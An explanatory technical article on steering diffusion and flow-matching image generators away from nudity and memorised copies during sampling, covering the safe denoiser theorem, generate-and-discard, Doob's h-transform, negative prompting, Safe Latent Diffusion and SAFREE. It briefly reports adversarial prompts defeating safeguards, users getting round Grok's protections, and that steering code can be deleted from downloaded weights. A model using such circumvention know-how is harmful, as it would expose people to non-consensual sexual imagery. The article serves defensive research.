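# Steering image generators away from unwanted outputs during sampling, and what it costs in image quality

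## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where it can be steered

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. It starts with an array of random numbers and, in a series of small steps, turns it into an image that fits the user's prompt. Because the image forms gradually, a developer can adjust the steps to avoid unwanted results, such as a sexual image or a copy of somebody's photograph.

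Copying of this sort has turned up in a deployed system, Stability AI's diffusion model Stable Diffusion. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice found that at least one user of certain earlier versions would have got pictures with the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images in them, according to a summary by the law firm Katten. The court called the infringement "both historic and extremely limited".

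### Adding noise and estimating the clean image

Training starts with damage. A program takes a clean image x from the training set and mixes it with noise:

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each number in the image, and t indicates how far the noising has progressed. When t is near zero, α_t is close to 1 and σ_t is close to 0, so x_t is nearly the clean image. When t is near its maximum, x_t is almost entirely noise. Families of models differ in how α_t and σ_t change with t. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which adds noise in many small steps. Each step shrinks the image's values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. Because independent Gaussian noises sum to Gaussian noise, the formula above can go directly to any noise level.

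The network has to recover the clean image x from the noisy image x_t, but it usually can't, because many different clean images could have produced the same x_t. Training penalises the squared error of its guess, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those clean images, weighted by how probable each is given x_t. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) describes this kind of average, a conditional expectation, as the best prediction of one quantity from another. The trained network's estimate of this average is the denoiser, written D(x_t) below.

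Many networks predict the noise and not the image, but the one gives the other. If ε_θ(x_t) is the predicted noise, then solving the mixing formula for x gives

D(x_t) ≈ (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t)) / α_t

For this reason, *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats networks that predict the noise, the clean image or a velocity as equivalent. It works with the clean image because that is the easiest to interpret.

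As a toy example of how the denoiser behaves, suppose an image is a single pixel, either black (−1) or white (+1) with equal chance, and its noisy value is 0.5. Under heavy noise, with α_t = 0.1 and α_t² + σ_t² = 1 as in the DDPM, that value gives almost no information about the original pixel. The exact average is 0.05, a middling grey that matches neither possible image. Under light noise, with α_t = 0.9, the same noisy value gives an average of 0.98, almost pure white. Similarly, for full-sized images, the denoiser returns a blurry mix of the possible images early on, and the blur sharpens as the noise falls. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, call this process coarse-to-fine because broad structure settles before detail.

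### The score

Much of the literature on steering uses a second quantity, the score. It is the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the probability density of noisy images at level t. It points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Nobody can write p_t down for photographs, so it is a stroke of luck that the denoiser already contains the gradient. The link is Tweedie's formula:

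α_t D(x_t) = x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)

*Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) sketches the derivation. The noisy versions of one clean image x follow a Gaussian centered at α_t x, and the gradient of its log density is −(x_t − α_t x)/σ_t². The density p_t is a mixture of these Gaussians, one for every clean image. The gradient of log p_t is therefore an average of the individual gradients, with the same weights that define the denoiser. Under those weights, the average of x is D(x_t), and rearranging gives the formula. In terms of the predicted noise, the score is −ε_θ(x_t)/σ_t.

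In the one-pixel example under light noise, the score at 0.5 is (0.9 × 0.98 − 0.5)/0.19, or about 2. It is positive, so the density rises towards white.

The score is convenient for steering because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If a developer wants images that are probable under the model and also satisfy some further condition, the target is a product of two terms, so its score is the model's own score plus a correction. By Tweedie's formula, adding a correction g to the score is equivalent to adding (σ_t²/α_t) g to the denoiser, so a method stated in one form can always be restated in the other.

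### One sampling step

To make an image, the sampler begins at pure noise and moves through a decreasing sequence of noise levels. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, write the step from level t down to a lower level s as

x_s = α_s D(x_t) + (σ_s/σ_t)(x_t − α_t D(x_t))

The bracket on the right is the estimated noise, which is what remains of x_t after subtracting the estimated image. So the step splits the current array into an image part and a noise part, then mixes them again in the proportions for level s. Going from α_t = 0.9 to α_s = 0.95 moves the toy pixel from 0.5 to about 0.66. The denoiser's estimate of the final value was already 0.98, but the sampler moves only part of the way there before running the network again on the less noisy array.

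This step adds no randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Other samplers add new noise at every step. Deterministic samplers are useful for steering experiments because a researcher can rerun the same starting noise with steering turned off and compare the two pictures.

The network enters the formula only through D(x_t), and most steering changes this term. Adding δ to D(x_t), with everything else unchanged, moves the next array by (α_s − α_t σ_s/σ_t) δ. In the toy step that factor is about 0.3, and later steps can still smooth over any roughness the correction causes. At the last step σ_s is 0 and α_s is 1, so the factor is 1 and all of δ goes into the finished picture. Any added term that pushes the image away from something is negative guidance. The same model and sampler without it is the unsteered model, the natural baseline for every comparison.

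Many newer generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. In the Gaussian version, the mixing formula is x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε, so α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t. The network learns a velocity v, the direction from image to noise, and a step is x_s = x_t + (s − t) v(x_t). The velocity is the expected noise minus the expected image, which equals (x_t − D(x_t))/t. Substituting this for v gives exactly the diffusion step above, so steering that works through the denoiser also applies to flow matching. The direction of time can differ between papers. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) puts noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, the reverse of the convention here.

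### Following a prompt

So far no prompt has appeared. A text-to-image network takes the prompt c as an extra input, and with an empty prompt the same network gives a prompt-free estimate. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) combines the two at every step:

D_CFG = D(x_t) + λ (D(x_t, c) − D(x_t))

With λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is the prompted estimate. In practice people set λ above 1, which extends the line from the unprompted estimate past the prompted one.

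CFG makes images match the prompt more closely but, as Koulischer and colleagues note, reduces their variety. Roughly, it multiplies the model's distribution by the probability that an image fits the prompt, raised to the power λ. For example, two pictures of dogs might be equally likely without a prompt, but an obvious dog has a 0.9 chance of fitting the word "dog" and an odd one has a 0.6 chance. At λ = 1, the obvious dog comes up 1.5 times as often. At λ = 5, it comes up about 7.6 times as often, which is 1.5 to the fifth power.

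CFG can also push pixels outside the valid brightness range. Say a pixel has brightness 0.4 in the prompt-free estimate and 0.6 in the prompted one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then λ = 3 gives 1.0 and λ = 5 gives 1.4, which is brighter than white. Both estimates are averages of possible images, but the result is an extrapolation from them and is not guaranteed to be such an average. Negative guidance often uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so it can cause the same problem, and it is usually added to CFG.

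Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, as the High Court of Justice explained, and most current systems share this design. An encoder network first compresses each image into a much smaller array, called the latent. All the noising and denoising happens there, and a decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. So x in the equations is normally a latent. A method that steers away from example photographs has to encode them first, and two latents that are close together do not necessarily represent images that look alike to a person.

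### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can change the weights of the network, change the sampling, or put filters before and after the generator.

Retraining changes the model itself. Most work of this type fine-tunes selected layers until the model no longer produces a given concept. Koulischer and colleagues say the hard part is removing that concept without harming the rest. Kim and colleagues add in the Safe Denoisers paper that fine-tuning takes a lot of computing and risks making the model worse at tasks it should keep. To limit copying of training images, developers can also use differentially private training, which adds noise during learning to formally limit memorisation but often lowers image quality noticeably.

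Filters don't change the generator. Some block or rewrite prompts, and others run a classifier over finished images and withhold unwanted ones. In its dispute with Getty, Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the disputed examples, and Getty then dropped that part of its claim because it had substantially got what it wanted. Blocking known prompts is easy, but it doesn't stop other wordings from producing the same picture.

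*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that the chatbot Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, after users began flooding it in late December 2025 with requests to alter real photographs. Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok in November 2026. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company replied that its protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people, and that users had worked aggressively to get around them. The image model Grok received in December 2024 was autoregressive, according to xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), which means that it predicts an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. Its outputs can be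 filtered, as any generator's can, but methods that correct a denoiser don't apply to it.

Sampling-time control lies between the other two. It needs no retraining, and a developer can turn it on or off for each request. If a photographer objects to a copied picture, an operator can immediately add that picture to the negation set, the collection of example images that the sampler must stay away from. Sampling-time control can also be combined with other measures. Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that attackers had written to produce nudity, and 96.2 per cent of the prompts succeeded. SAFREE, a method that alters the unsafe words in the prompt's internal representation, reduced this to 60.1 per cent, and steering away from example images reduced it to 63.3 per cent. Using both reduced it to 46.9 per cent, so the two methods block partly different sets of attacks.

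The main weakness of steering is that the safeguard is a few lines of code outside the network, which anyone who has the weights can delete. This matters much more for models that people download, such as Stable Diffusion, than for models that a company runs on its own servers. Steering can also increase computing time, since some methods run the network again at every step to estimate the unwanted direction. Distilled models, which Lai and colleagues describe, learn to imitate a slow model's output in a few steps or even one, so steering has very few chances to correct the image.

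### What counts as unwanted, and how researchers score it

Unwanted outputs come in three kinds, and they differ mainly in how a developer can specify them.

Some content, such as nudity, violence, or a named artist's style, is easy to describe in words. A classifier can judge whether an image matches the description, but vague wording makes that judgment less precise.

Copies of particular images are a different kind of target, because a description of one would also cover thousands of harmless images. A memorised image is a training image that the model reproduces closely, in whole or in part. The Getty watermark is an example of partial reproduction. Memorisation doesn't require a stored file, since the High Court of Justice stated that Stable Diffusion, which reproduced the watermark, does not store its training data. Such copies can be hard to count. Katten reports that the court could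 not determine the true scale of the watermarked outputs. CMS, another law firm, reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that one of the trade mark findings did not cover two other versions of the model, because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated watermarked images with them.

Finally, a developer may want to exclude every member of a category. Researchers mostly study this on small labelled datasets. For example, Koulischer and colleagues remove one class from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and from CIFAR10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes. These tests are appealing because researchers know the right result, which is that the other nine classes should come out as before. For all three kinds, the ideal is the safe distribution, which is the model's own distribution of images with the unwanted ones removed and the rest kept in proportion.

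Experiments use several metrics to report how close a method comes to this goal. These are also called scores, but they are unrelated to the gradient above, which has the same name. The first and last metrics in this list measure protection, and the others measure aspects of quality, ideally including quality on benign prompts, which contain no request for unwanted content.

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts that still yield an image a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better.
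- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) says how far a batch of generated images lies from a batch of reference images in the feature space of a neural network, and lower is better.
- FD-DINOv2 is the same distance with features from a different network, DINOv2.
- CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its prompt according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, and higher is better.
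- Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, while recall is the share of real images that the generator covers.
- SSCD is a similarity score made for detecting copied images, and a high value means a near copy.

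## The distribution a steered sampler should draw from

To judge a steering method, a researcher needs to know what perfect steering would produce. Let p(x) be the probability density of finished images from the unsteered model, for a given prompt and CFG factor. The safe distribution is then

p_safe(x) = 1_safe(x) p(x) / Z_safe

The indicator 1_safe(x) is 1 for an allowed image and 0 for an unwanted one. Z_safe is the total probability of allowed images under p, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The total probability of unwanted images is Z_unsafe = 1 − Z_safe.

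Suppose a prompt about a beach gives empty landscapes 50 per cent of the time, families 40 per cent and nudes 10 per cent. With nudes removed, the safe distribution has 55.6 per cent landscapes and 44.4 per cent families, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 4. A sampler that turned every nude into a landscape would also be safe but would change the ratio to 6 to 4.

Keeping the proportions also removes the unwanted images with the smallest possible change to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of a distribution q from p is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. For any q without unwanted images, it equals the divergence of q from p_safe plus log(1/Z_safe). The second term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only if q is p_safe. In the beach example, the divergence from p is 0.105 for the safe distribution, 0.109 for the sampler that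 favours landscapes, and 0.693 for one that makes only landscapes.

The definition refers to the model's outputs because a model trained on clean data can still produce unsafe images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on different datasets and tested each version on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them adversarial. When they removed every training image that one classifier flagged, 16.6 per cent of outputs were still unsafe. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered this only to 13.6 per cent. They attribute much of what remained to the model's ability to combine what it has learned into new pictures.

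### Generate and discard

The simplest way to draw from the safe distribution is to run the unsteered model, test the finished image, and start again with new noise if the image is unwanted. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025) call this "generate and discard" in *Shielded Diffusion*. If the test is perfect, the method is exact. A safe image x comes out on the first try with probability p(x), on the second with probability Z_unsafe p(x), on the third with probability Z_unsafe² p(x), and so on, and these probabilities sum to p(x)/Z_safe. The method works for any CFG factor and any type of generator because it only uses finished images.

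The drawback is that the method needs an average of 1/Z_safe runs per kept image, as Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) note in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*. If 10 per cent of images are unwanted, that is only 1.1 runs. But for the adversarial nudity prompts in the Safe Denoisers paper, an average of 96.2 per cent are unwanted, so each kept image takes about 26 runs. At the 3.18 seconds per image that Kim and colleagues measured on one graphics card, that is about 84 seconds.

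Real tests also make mistakes. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) describes two common classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, as imperfect proxies for policy violations. Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of unwanted images and never flags an allowed one. If a prompt produces 10 per cent unwanted images, about 0.6 per cent of the kept images are unwanted. At 96.2 per cent, the share rises to 56 per cent, because the loop keeps drawing until an image passes the classifier.

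Still, generate-and-discard is the natural yardstick for steering. A steered sampler is useful if it comes close to the same distribution in fewer runs.

### The safe denoiser

To draw from the safe distribution in a single run, a sampler needs that distribution's denoiser, which gives the average of the allowed clean images that could have become x_t when noise was added. Kim and colleagues call this the safe denoiser, E_safe. The unsafe denoiser, E_unsafe, gives the same average over unwanted images, and E_data is the ordinary denoiser D(x_t).

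Let u be the probability, given x_t, that the clean image is unwanted. The ordinary denoiser averages over both groups, so

E_data = (1 − u) E_safe + u E_unsafe

Solving for E_safe gives

E_safe = E_data + β* (E_data − E_unsafe), with β* = u/(1 − u)

This is Theorem 3.2 of the Safe Denoisers paper. The weight β* is the odds that the noisy image comes from the unwanted part of the distribution.

Kim and colleagues prove the theorem with integrals. Let q(x_t | x) be the density of the noisy image given the clean one. The integral of x p(x) q(x_t | x) over allowed images is the integral over all images minus the integral over unwanted ones. In terms of the three denoisers, this means

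Z_safe p_safe,t E_safe = p_t E_data − Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t E_unsafe

where p_safe,t and p_unsafe,t are the densities of noisy allowed and noisy unwanted images at x_t. Now divide by Z_safe p_safe,t. The coefficient of E_unsafe becomes −β*, with

β* = Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t / (Z_safe p_safe,t)

Since p_t = Z_safe p_safe,t + Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t, the coefficient of E_data is 1 + β*, which completes the proof. By Bayes' rule, the numerator of β* is u p_t and the denominator is (1 − u) p_t, so β* equals u/(1 − u), the same odds as before.

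Like CFG, the formula extrapolates from two averages, but with the exact weight β*, the result is always an average of allowed images. This weight is close to zero when x_t almost certainly leads to an allowed image, and it grows without limit as u approaches 1. The network supplies E_data, but a sampler has to estimate E_unsafe and β*. Practical methods differ mainly in how they estimate these two quantities.

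Koulischer and colleagues derive the same weight from the score. The target of their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, is proportional to p_t(x_t)(1 − u), so the correction to the score is ∇ log(1 − u). By the chain rule,

∇ log(1 − u) = −(u/(1 − u)) ∇ log u

By Bayes' rule, ∇ log u is the score of the noisy unwanted images minus the score of all noisy images. So the method subtracts this difference, multiplied by the odds, p/(1 − p). Tweedie's formula turns the scores into denoisers, which gives the safe denoiser theorem. As a check, they removed one component from a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the odds can be computed exactly. Pushing away from that component gave the same result as using CFG to steer towards the others.

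### A two-point example

For example, a one-pixel image might be black (−1) with probability 0.9 and white (+1) with probability 0.1, where white is unwanted. We set α_t = σ_t = 1 to simplify the arithmetic and assume the noisy value is 0.5.

The Gaussian density at 0.5 is proportional to exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.325 if the pixel is black and exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.882 if it is white. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.2922 and 0.0882, so the odds of white are 0.302 and u is 0.232. The ordinary denoiser returns 0.768 × (−1) + 0.232 × 1 = −0.536. The unsafe denoiser returns +1, since white is the only unwanted value. The theorem gives

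−0.536 + 0.302 × (−0.536 − 1) = −1

which is the only allowed value. The table repeats the calculation for two other noisy values, and also for half and double the correct weight.

| Noisy value | Odds of white | No steering | Half weight | Exact weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.006 | −0.989 | −0.994 | −1 | −1.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.302 | −0.536 | −0.768 | −1 | −1.464 |
| 2.5 | 16.5 | 0.886 | −0.057 | −1 | −2.886 |

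At −1.5 the pixel is almost certainly black already, so steering changes little and a wrong weight does little harm. A wrong weight matters much more at 2.5, where the pixel is probably white. Half the correct weight leaves some white in the average, and double the correct weight gives an impossible value, darker than black.

Kim and colleagues made the same comparison with points in a plane. With half the weight, some samples landed in the unwanted region. With the exact weight, samples avoided that region and covered the whole allowed area. With double the weight, they also avoided allowed points near the unwanted region. The pixel example has no nearby allowed values to lose, so too much weight produces an impossible brightness instead. In real images, too much weight could cause both problems.

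### Conditioning on the outcome

Probability theory has a general method for making a random process end in a chosen set, Doob's h-transform. Let h(x_t) be the probability that a run now at x_t will end in an allowed image, so h = 1 − u. Suppose the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. Given that the run ends in an allowed image, Bayes' rule gives the probability of moving from x_t to x_s:

P(x_s | x_t, allowed) = P(x_s | x_t) × h(x_s)/h(x_t)

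Steps that improve the chance of ending at an allowed image therefore become more likely. For very small steps, this is equivalent to adding ∇ log h to the score. Guo and colleagues prove that the finished images then follow the conditional distribution exactly if the sampler also reweights its starting noise by h. When sampling starts from almost pure noise, h is nearly constant there, so the reweighting changes little.

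Since h = 1 − u, this correction is the same ∇ log(1 − u) as in Dynamic Negative Guidance. In the pixel example at 0.5, the correction is −0.464, which again moves the denoiser from −0.536 to −1.

Computing h is difficult. The test for unwanted content applies to finished images, so at an early step h is an average over every way the run could end. *GibbsLens* (2026) explains that the conditioned process depends on all future steps, and Kirchhof and colleagues call the transform "generally intractable".

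A common shortcut is to apply the test to the denoiser's current estimate. In the pixel example, that estimate is −0.536, a dark grey. A test for white pixels would not flag it, so the sampler would make no correction, even though the run has a 23 per cent chance of ending in white.

In *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate h by simulating many completions of the run and counting how many satisfy the condition. In the simplest version, 50 sampling steps with 100 completions at each would take over 120,000 network evaluations instead of 50. Generate-and-discard would take fewer evaluations per allowed image unless fewer than about 1 image in 2,500 was allowed. Their full algorithm is more efficient, but they tested it on reinforcement-learning benchmarks, not images.

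Guo and colleagues instead train a second network on runs of the unsteered model to predict whether a run will end in the allowed set. Even a good estimate of h can have a poor gradient, so one version of their method learns the gradient separately.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can sample quickly from every conditional distribution of this general type. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The proof uses a distribution whose samples contain a secret and a scrambled copy of it. Anyone who could sample quickly given the scrambled copy could recover the secret.

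In these worst cases, generate-and-discard is close to the best possible method. The proof covers conditions on noisy linear measurements, such as the visible part of a damaged image, but not the condition that an image is outside a forbidden set. Generate-and-discard is already fast when allowed images are common, so this kind of hardness can matter only when they are rare.

### What exact steering costs

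Exact steering produces only images that the unsteered model could have made, and it makes every allowed image more likely by the same factor, 1/Z_safe. Allowed images don't get worse, and the only coverage the sampler loses is of the unwanted images, as intended.

Even exact steering can change quality metrics. If the reference images include the unwanted category, it lowers recall and will usually worsen FID. Koulischer and colleagues avoid this by leaving the removed class out of their reference images. Average quality can also shift if the removed images were better or worse than the rest.

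Any other damage, such as blur, strange colours or missing types of allowed image, comes from approximation. The estimate of β* or E_unsafe may be wrong, or the sampler may take too few steps. A CFG factor above 1 also introduces error, because the guided denoiser is then no longer a true average and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

Steering also amplifies the network's errors in E_data, because the theorem's formula multiplies E_data by 1 + β*. For the pixel at 2.5, this factor is 17.5.

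Steering can change a picture without making it worse. Suppose brightness is uniform between 0 and 1 and values above 0.9 are unwanted. In one dimension, a deterministic sampler keeps its starting values in order, so the middle starting value leads to the median of the output distribution. The median is 0.5 without steering and 0.45 with exact steering. Both values are allowed, and neither is better. Comparing steered and unsteered pictures from the same starting noise can therefore overstate the harm.

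For benign prompts, steering should ideally change the distribution very little. Friedrich and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of outputs for safe prompts were unsafe, whatever the training data. Removing those images and keeping the rest in proportion should barely affect quality, so if a steering method makes benign images much worse, the goal itself is not the cause.

### Fuzzy boundaries

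The definition assumes that every image is either allowed or unwanted, but classifiers often disagree. In the same study, one classifier flagged 1.2 per cent of the training images, while discarding every image flagged by at least one of four classifiers removed 14.7 per cent of the pool.

One solution is to replace the indicator 1_safe(x) with an acceptability a(x) between 0 and 1. For example, an image that a quarter of reviewers object to might get 0.75, though how to choose a(x) is a policy decision. Generate-and-discard then keeps each image with probability a(x), and the proof of the theorem still works with 1 − a(x) in place of the unsafe indicator. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023) similarly extends the h-transform from hard constraints to soft ones. As *SDDBMs* (2026) notes, a soft weight only reweights the original distribution,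 so it can't introduce images the model would never make.

Another problem arises when a developer describes the unwanted content by a second distribution, such as the images a model makes for an unwanted prompt, because some images may be likely under both the wanted and the unwanted distribution. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* that most methods define a steering rule without an explicit target distribution, and so can suppress valid images in the overlap.

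Their own target keeps an image only if its density under the wanted distribution is more than γ times its density under the unwanted one, where γ is above 1. With γ = 2, the target keeps an image that is three times as likely under the wanted distribution as under the unwanted one, but drops an image that is only 1.5 times as likely. This rule comes from rewarding overlap with the wanted distribution and penalising overlap with the unwanted one γ times as heavily. They break ties between targets by choosing the one with the smallest KL divergence from the wanted distribution. If the unwanted distribution is the unwanted part of the model's own output, the result is the safe distribution again.

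Wang and colleagues also tested existing methods on a mixture of 40 Gaussians. The Safe Denoiser weakened or lost some allowed clusters near unwanted ones, which they attribute to its use of the unwanted density alone. The flaw is in the practical algorithm, not the theorem, because the algorithm replaces the denominator of the theorem's ratio β* with a constant.

### Prompts with few allowed images

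The definition works least well when nearly every likely image for a prompt is unwanted. According to *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), the Safe Denoiser assumes that the training data contains much more safe than unsafe material. That may be true of the whole dataset, but for the adversarial nudity prompts, unsafe images outnumber safe ones by about 25 to 1.

At the start of sampling, x_t contains almost no information about the final image, so β* is about 25 for such a prompt. Steering avoids the extra runs that generate-and-discard needs, but it amplifies the network's errors by a factor of 1 + β*, or about 26. Generate-and-discard needs the same number of runs on average, because both numbers equal 1/Z_safe. Zhu and colleagues find that their estimated correction explodes when h is small, so they set a minimum for the estimate of h. They attribute the instability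 to the pretrained model, which rarely produces what the condition requires.

Even exact steering might give poor results here, because the few allowed images may be ones that ignore the prompt, and rescaling makes each of them 26 times as likely. If there are no allowed images, Z_safe is zero and the safe distribution doesn't exist. The system then has to refuse the request or change the prompt, and a changed prompt has a different p and therefore a different safe distribution.

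## Steering away from a concept described in words

The easiest way to specify unwanted content is to name it, for example as "nudity" or "weapons". Adding "without" and these words to an ordinary prompt doesn't work well, because the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, handles negation poorly. In an example from Koulischer and colleagues, a prompt for a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache" almost always yields a man with one. Many generators therefore accept a second text, the negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not show.

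### Negative prompting

The network processes the negative prompt c− like any other prompt. D(x_t, c−) is then its estimate of the clean image on the assumption that the image shows the unwanted concept, and the sampler moves away from this estimate:

D_NP = D(x_t) − λ (D(x_t, c−) − D(x_t))

This is the CFG formula with the sign reversed. Users normally also have a prompt c that the picture should follow. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe a common way to combine the two, in which the estimate for the negative prompt takes the place of the prompt-free estimate in CFG:

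D(x_t, c−) + λ (D(x_t, c) − D(x_t, c−))

Multiplying this out gives ordinary CFG minus (λ − 1)(D(x_t, c−) − D(x_t)). At λ = 7.5, a common CFG factor for Stable Diffusion, the push away from the unwanted concept has a weight of 6.5 at every step. Lowering λ to weaken this push also loosens the fit to the wanted prompt.

Negative prompting is popular partly because it takes no extra time. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured 3.20 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 both with and without it.

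### Why a constant push goes wrong

Koulischer and colleagues found two faults in the formula. One is that the distribution it implies changes the proportions of harmless images as well as removing unwanted ones. CFG multiplies by a power of the probability that an image fits the prompt, and reversing the sign means dividing by a power of the probability that the image shows the unwanted concept. In the beach example, suppose a classifier puts the chance of nudity at 0.001 for the landscapes (50 per cent of the pictures), 0.01 for the families (40 per cent) and 0.9 for the nudes (10 per cent). With λ = 1, the division gives weights of 500, 40 and 0.11. The nudes almost vanish, but landscapes now make up 93 per cent of the pictures, even though the families were harmless too.

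If the classifier were certain that the landscapes did not show the concept, it would give them a probability of zero, and their weight would be infinite. The distribution would then not be normalisable, meaning no rescaling could make its probabilities add up to 1. The exact correction avoids this problem because it multiplies by the probability that an image is allowed, which never exceeds 1.

The other fault is that negative prompting can push strongly where no push is needed. The one-pixel example, where black (−1) is allowed and white (+1) is unwanted, shows how this happens. The table compares the exact push on the denoiser with the push from negative prompting at λ = 1.

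| Noisy value | Chance of white | Exact push | Push at λ = 1 | Denoiser after push at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.6% | −0.01 | −1.99 | −2.98 |
| 0.5 | 23% | −0.46 | −1.54 | −2.07 |
| 2.5 | 94% | −1.89 | −0.11 | 0.77 |

The exact push grows with the chance of white, but the push from negative prompting shrinks, because its formula multiplies a constant weight by the difference between the ordinary estimate and the unwanted one. When nearly every image that fits x_t is unwanted, the two estimates are similar, so the push is small. Far from the unwanted concept, they differ widely, so the push is large. At 2.5, negative prompting therefore gives the pixel almost no push, although a strong one is needed. At −1.5, where almost no push is needed, it drives the pixel to an impossible value.

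Koulischer and colleagues plotted the same pattern for three points in a plane, but they warn against concluding too much from such simple cases. The distribution of real images is far more complicated, and negative prompting has proved useful in practice.

They also ran a small test on Stable Diffusion 2 with five prompts that tend to produce objects they don't mention. A prompt for a classic British breakfast, for instance, usually produces an egg. For each prompt, they tried a related negative prompt (such as "Egg, sausage") and an unrelated one (such as "The view of a skyline"), and used CLIP to measure how similar the steered picture was to the unsteered one. Ideally, only the related negative prompt should change the picture. With negative prompting, the two similarities differed by just 0.007 on average, so the unrelated prompt changed the pictures almost as much as the related one.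 The difference was 0.052 with their own method, which weights the push by the posterior odds. However, they tuned that method separately for each prompt and did not check with a classifier whether the objects were gone.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced, was an early attempt to push only where the picture needs it. Its negative prompt is a fixed list of 20 terms, ranging from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "vandalism". At each step the network makes three noise predictions: ε without a prompt, ε_p with the user's prompt and ε_S with the safety list. The sampler then uses

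ε + s_g (ε_p − ε − γ), with γ = μ (ε_S − ε)

where s_g is the CFG factor. Without γ, this is ordinary CFG. The weight μ takes a separate value for every number in the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S |ε_p − ε_S|) if ε_p − ε_S < τ_S, and μ = 0 otherwise

Here s_S is the safety scale and τ_S is a threshold. The original paper prints "max" in place of "min", but its text describes clipping the factor to avoid artefacts, which requires "min". Koulischer and colleagues also restate the formula with "min".

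In the medium setting, s_S is 1,000 and τ_S is 0.01. Suppose that for one number in the latent, ε_p is 0.20 and ε_S is 0.25. The difference of −0.05 is below the threshold, and 1,000 × 0.05 is 50, which the formula clips to give a weight μ of 1. If the two predictions swap values, the difference is +0.05 and the weight is 0. So μ acts almost like a switch. It depends on the sign of the difference as well as its size, and some differences can fall below the threshold even when the user's prompt has nothing to do with the safety list. This may be one reason SLD also changes harmless pictures.

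The sampler leaves γ out during a warm-up of up to 15 of the roughly 50 steps so that the overall composition can form. A momentum term carries part of the earlier corrections forward, which strengthens the correction to numbers that repeatedly need it. Momentum builds up even during the warm-up.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, from weak to maximum. For prompts that would otherwise produce nudity, the medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones add more clothing, such as a dress. The maximum setting has no warm-up and a threshold of 1.0, which nearly every number passes. They note that it often behaves much like negative prompting.

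The test of SLD used 4,703 prompts from real users, with ten images generated for each. About 1.5 per cent of the prompts counted as toxic by their wording, but two classifiers together flagged 39 per cent of the unsteered images as inappropriate. SLD's four settings reduced this to 29, 19, 13 and 9 per cent, while negative prompting with the same list gave 18 per cent. Since the classifiers' false positive rate is also about 9 per cent, the strongest setting may have removed nearly everything the classifiers can reliably detect.

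The evidence on quality is mixed. On captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, FID worsened from 14.43 without steering to 15.81 at the weak setting and 18.76 at the maximum. But in a survey, people rated the SLD picture as equal or better about 63 per cent of the time and preferred the unsteered picture the other 37 per cent. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that making images safer does not reduce their quality. Raters may also have responded to content, since the stronger settings did better in the survey. The researchers attribute this to more cheerful subjects, such as happy pets.

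### SAFREE: filtering the prompt's embedding

SAFREE acts earlier than SLD, on the embedding, the array of numbers that the text encoder makes from the prompt. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes SAFREE as filtering unsafe parts of the embedding and then adjusting the network's attention during sampling.

SAFREE starts from a list of unsafe phrases, whose embeddings span a subspace containing all their weighted sums. It measures how close the user's prompt lies to this subspace, chooses which words to alter, and reduces the unsafe part of their embeddings. For example, if a word's embedding is (3, 4) and the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis, removing the unsafe part leaves (0, 4). The denoiser then receives the filtered embedding for part of sampling.

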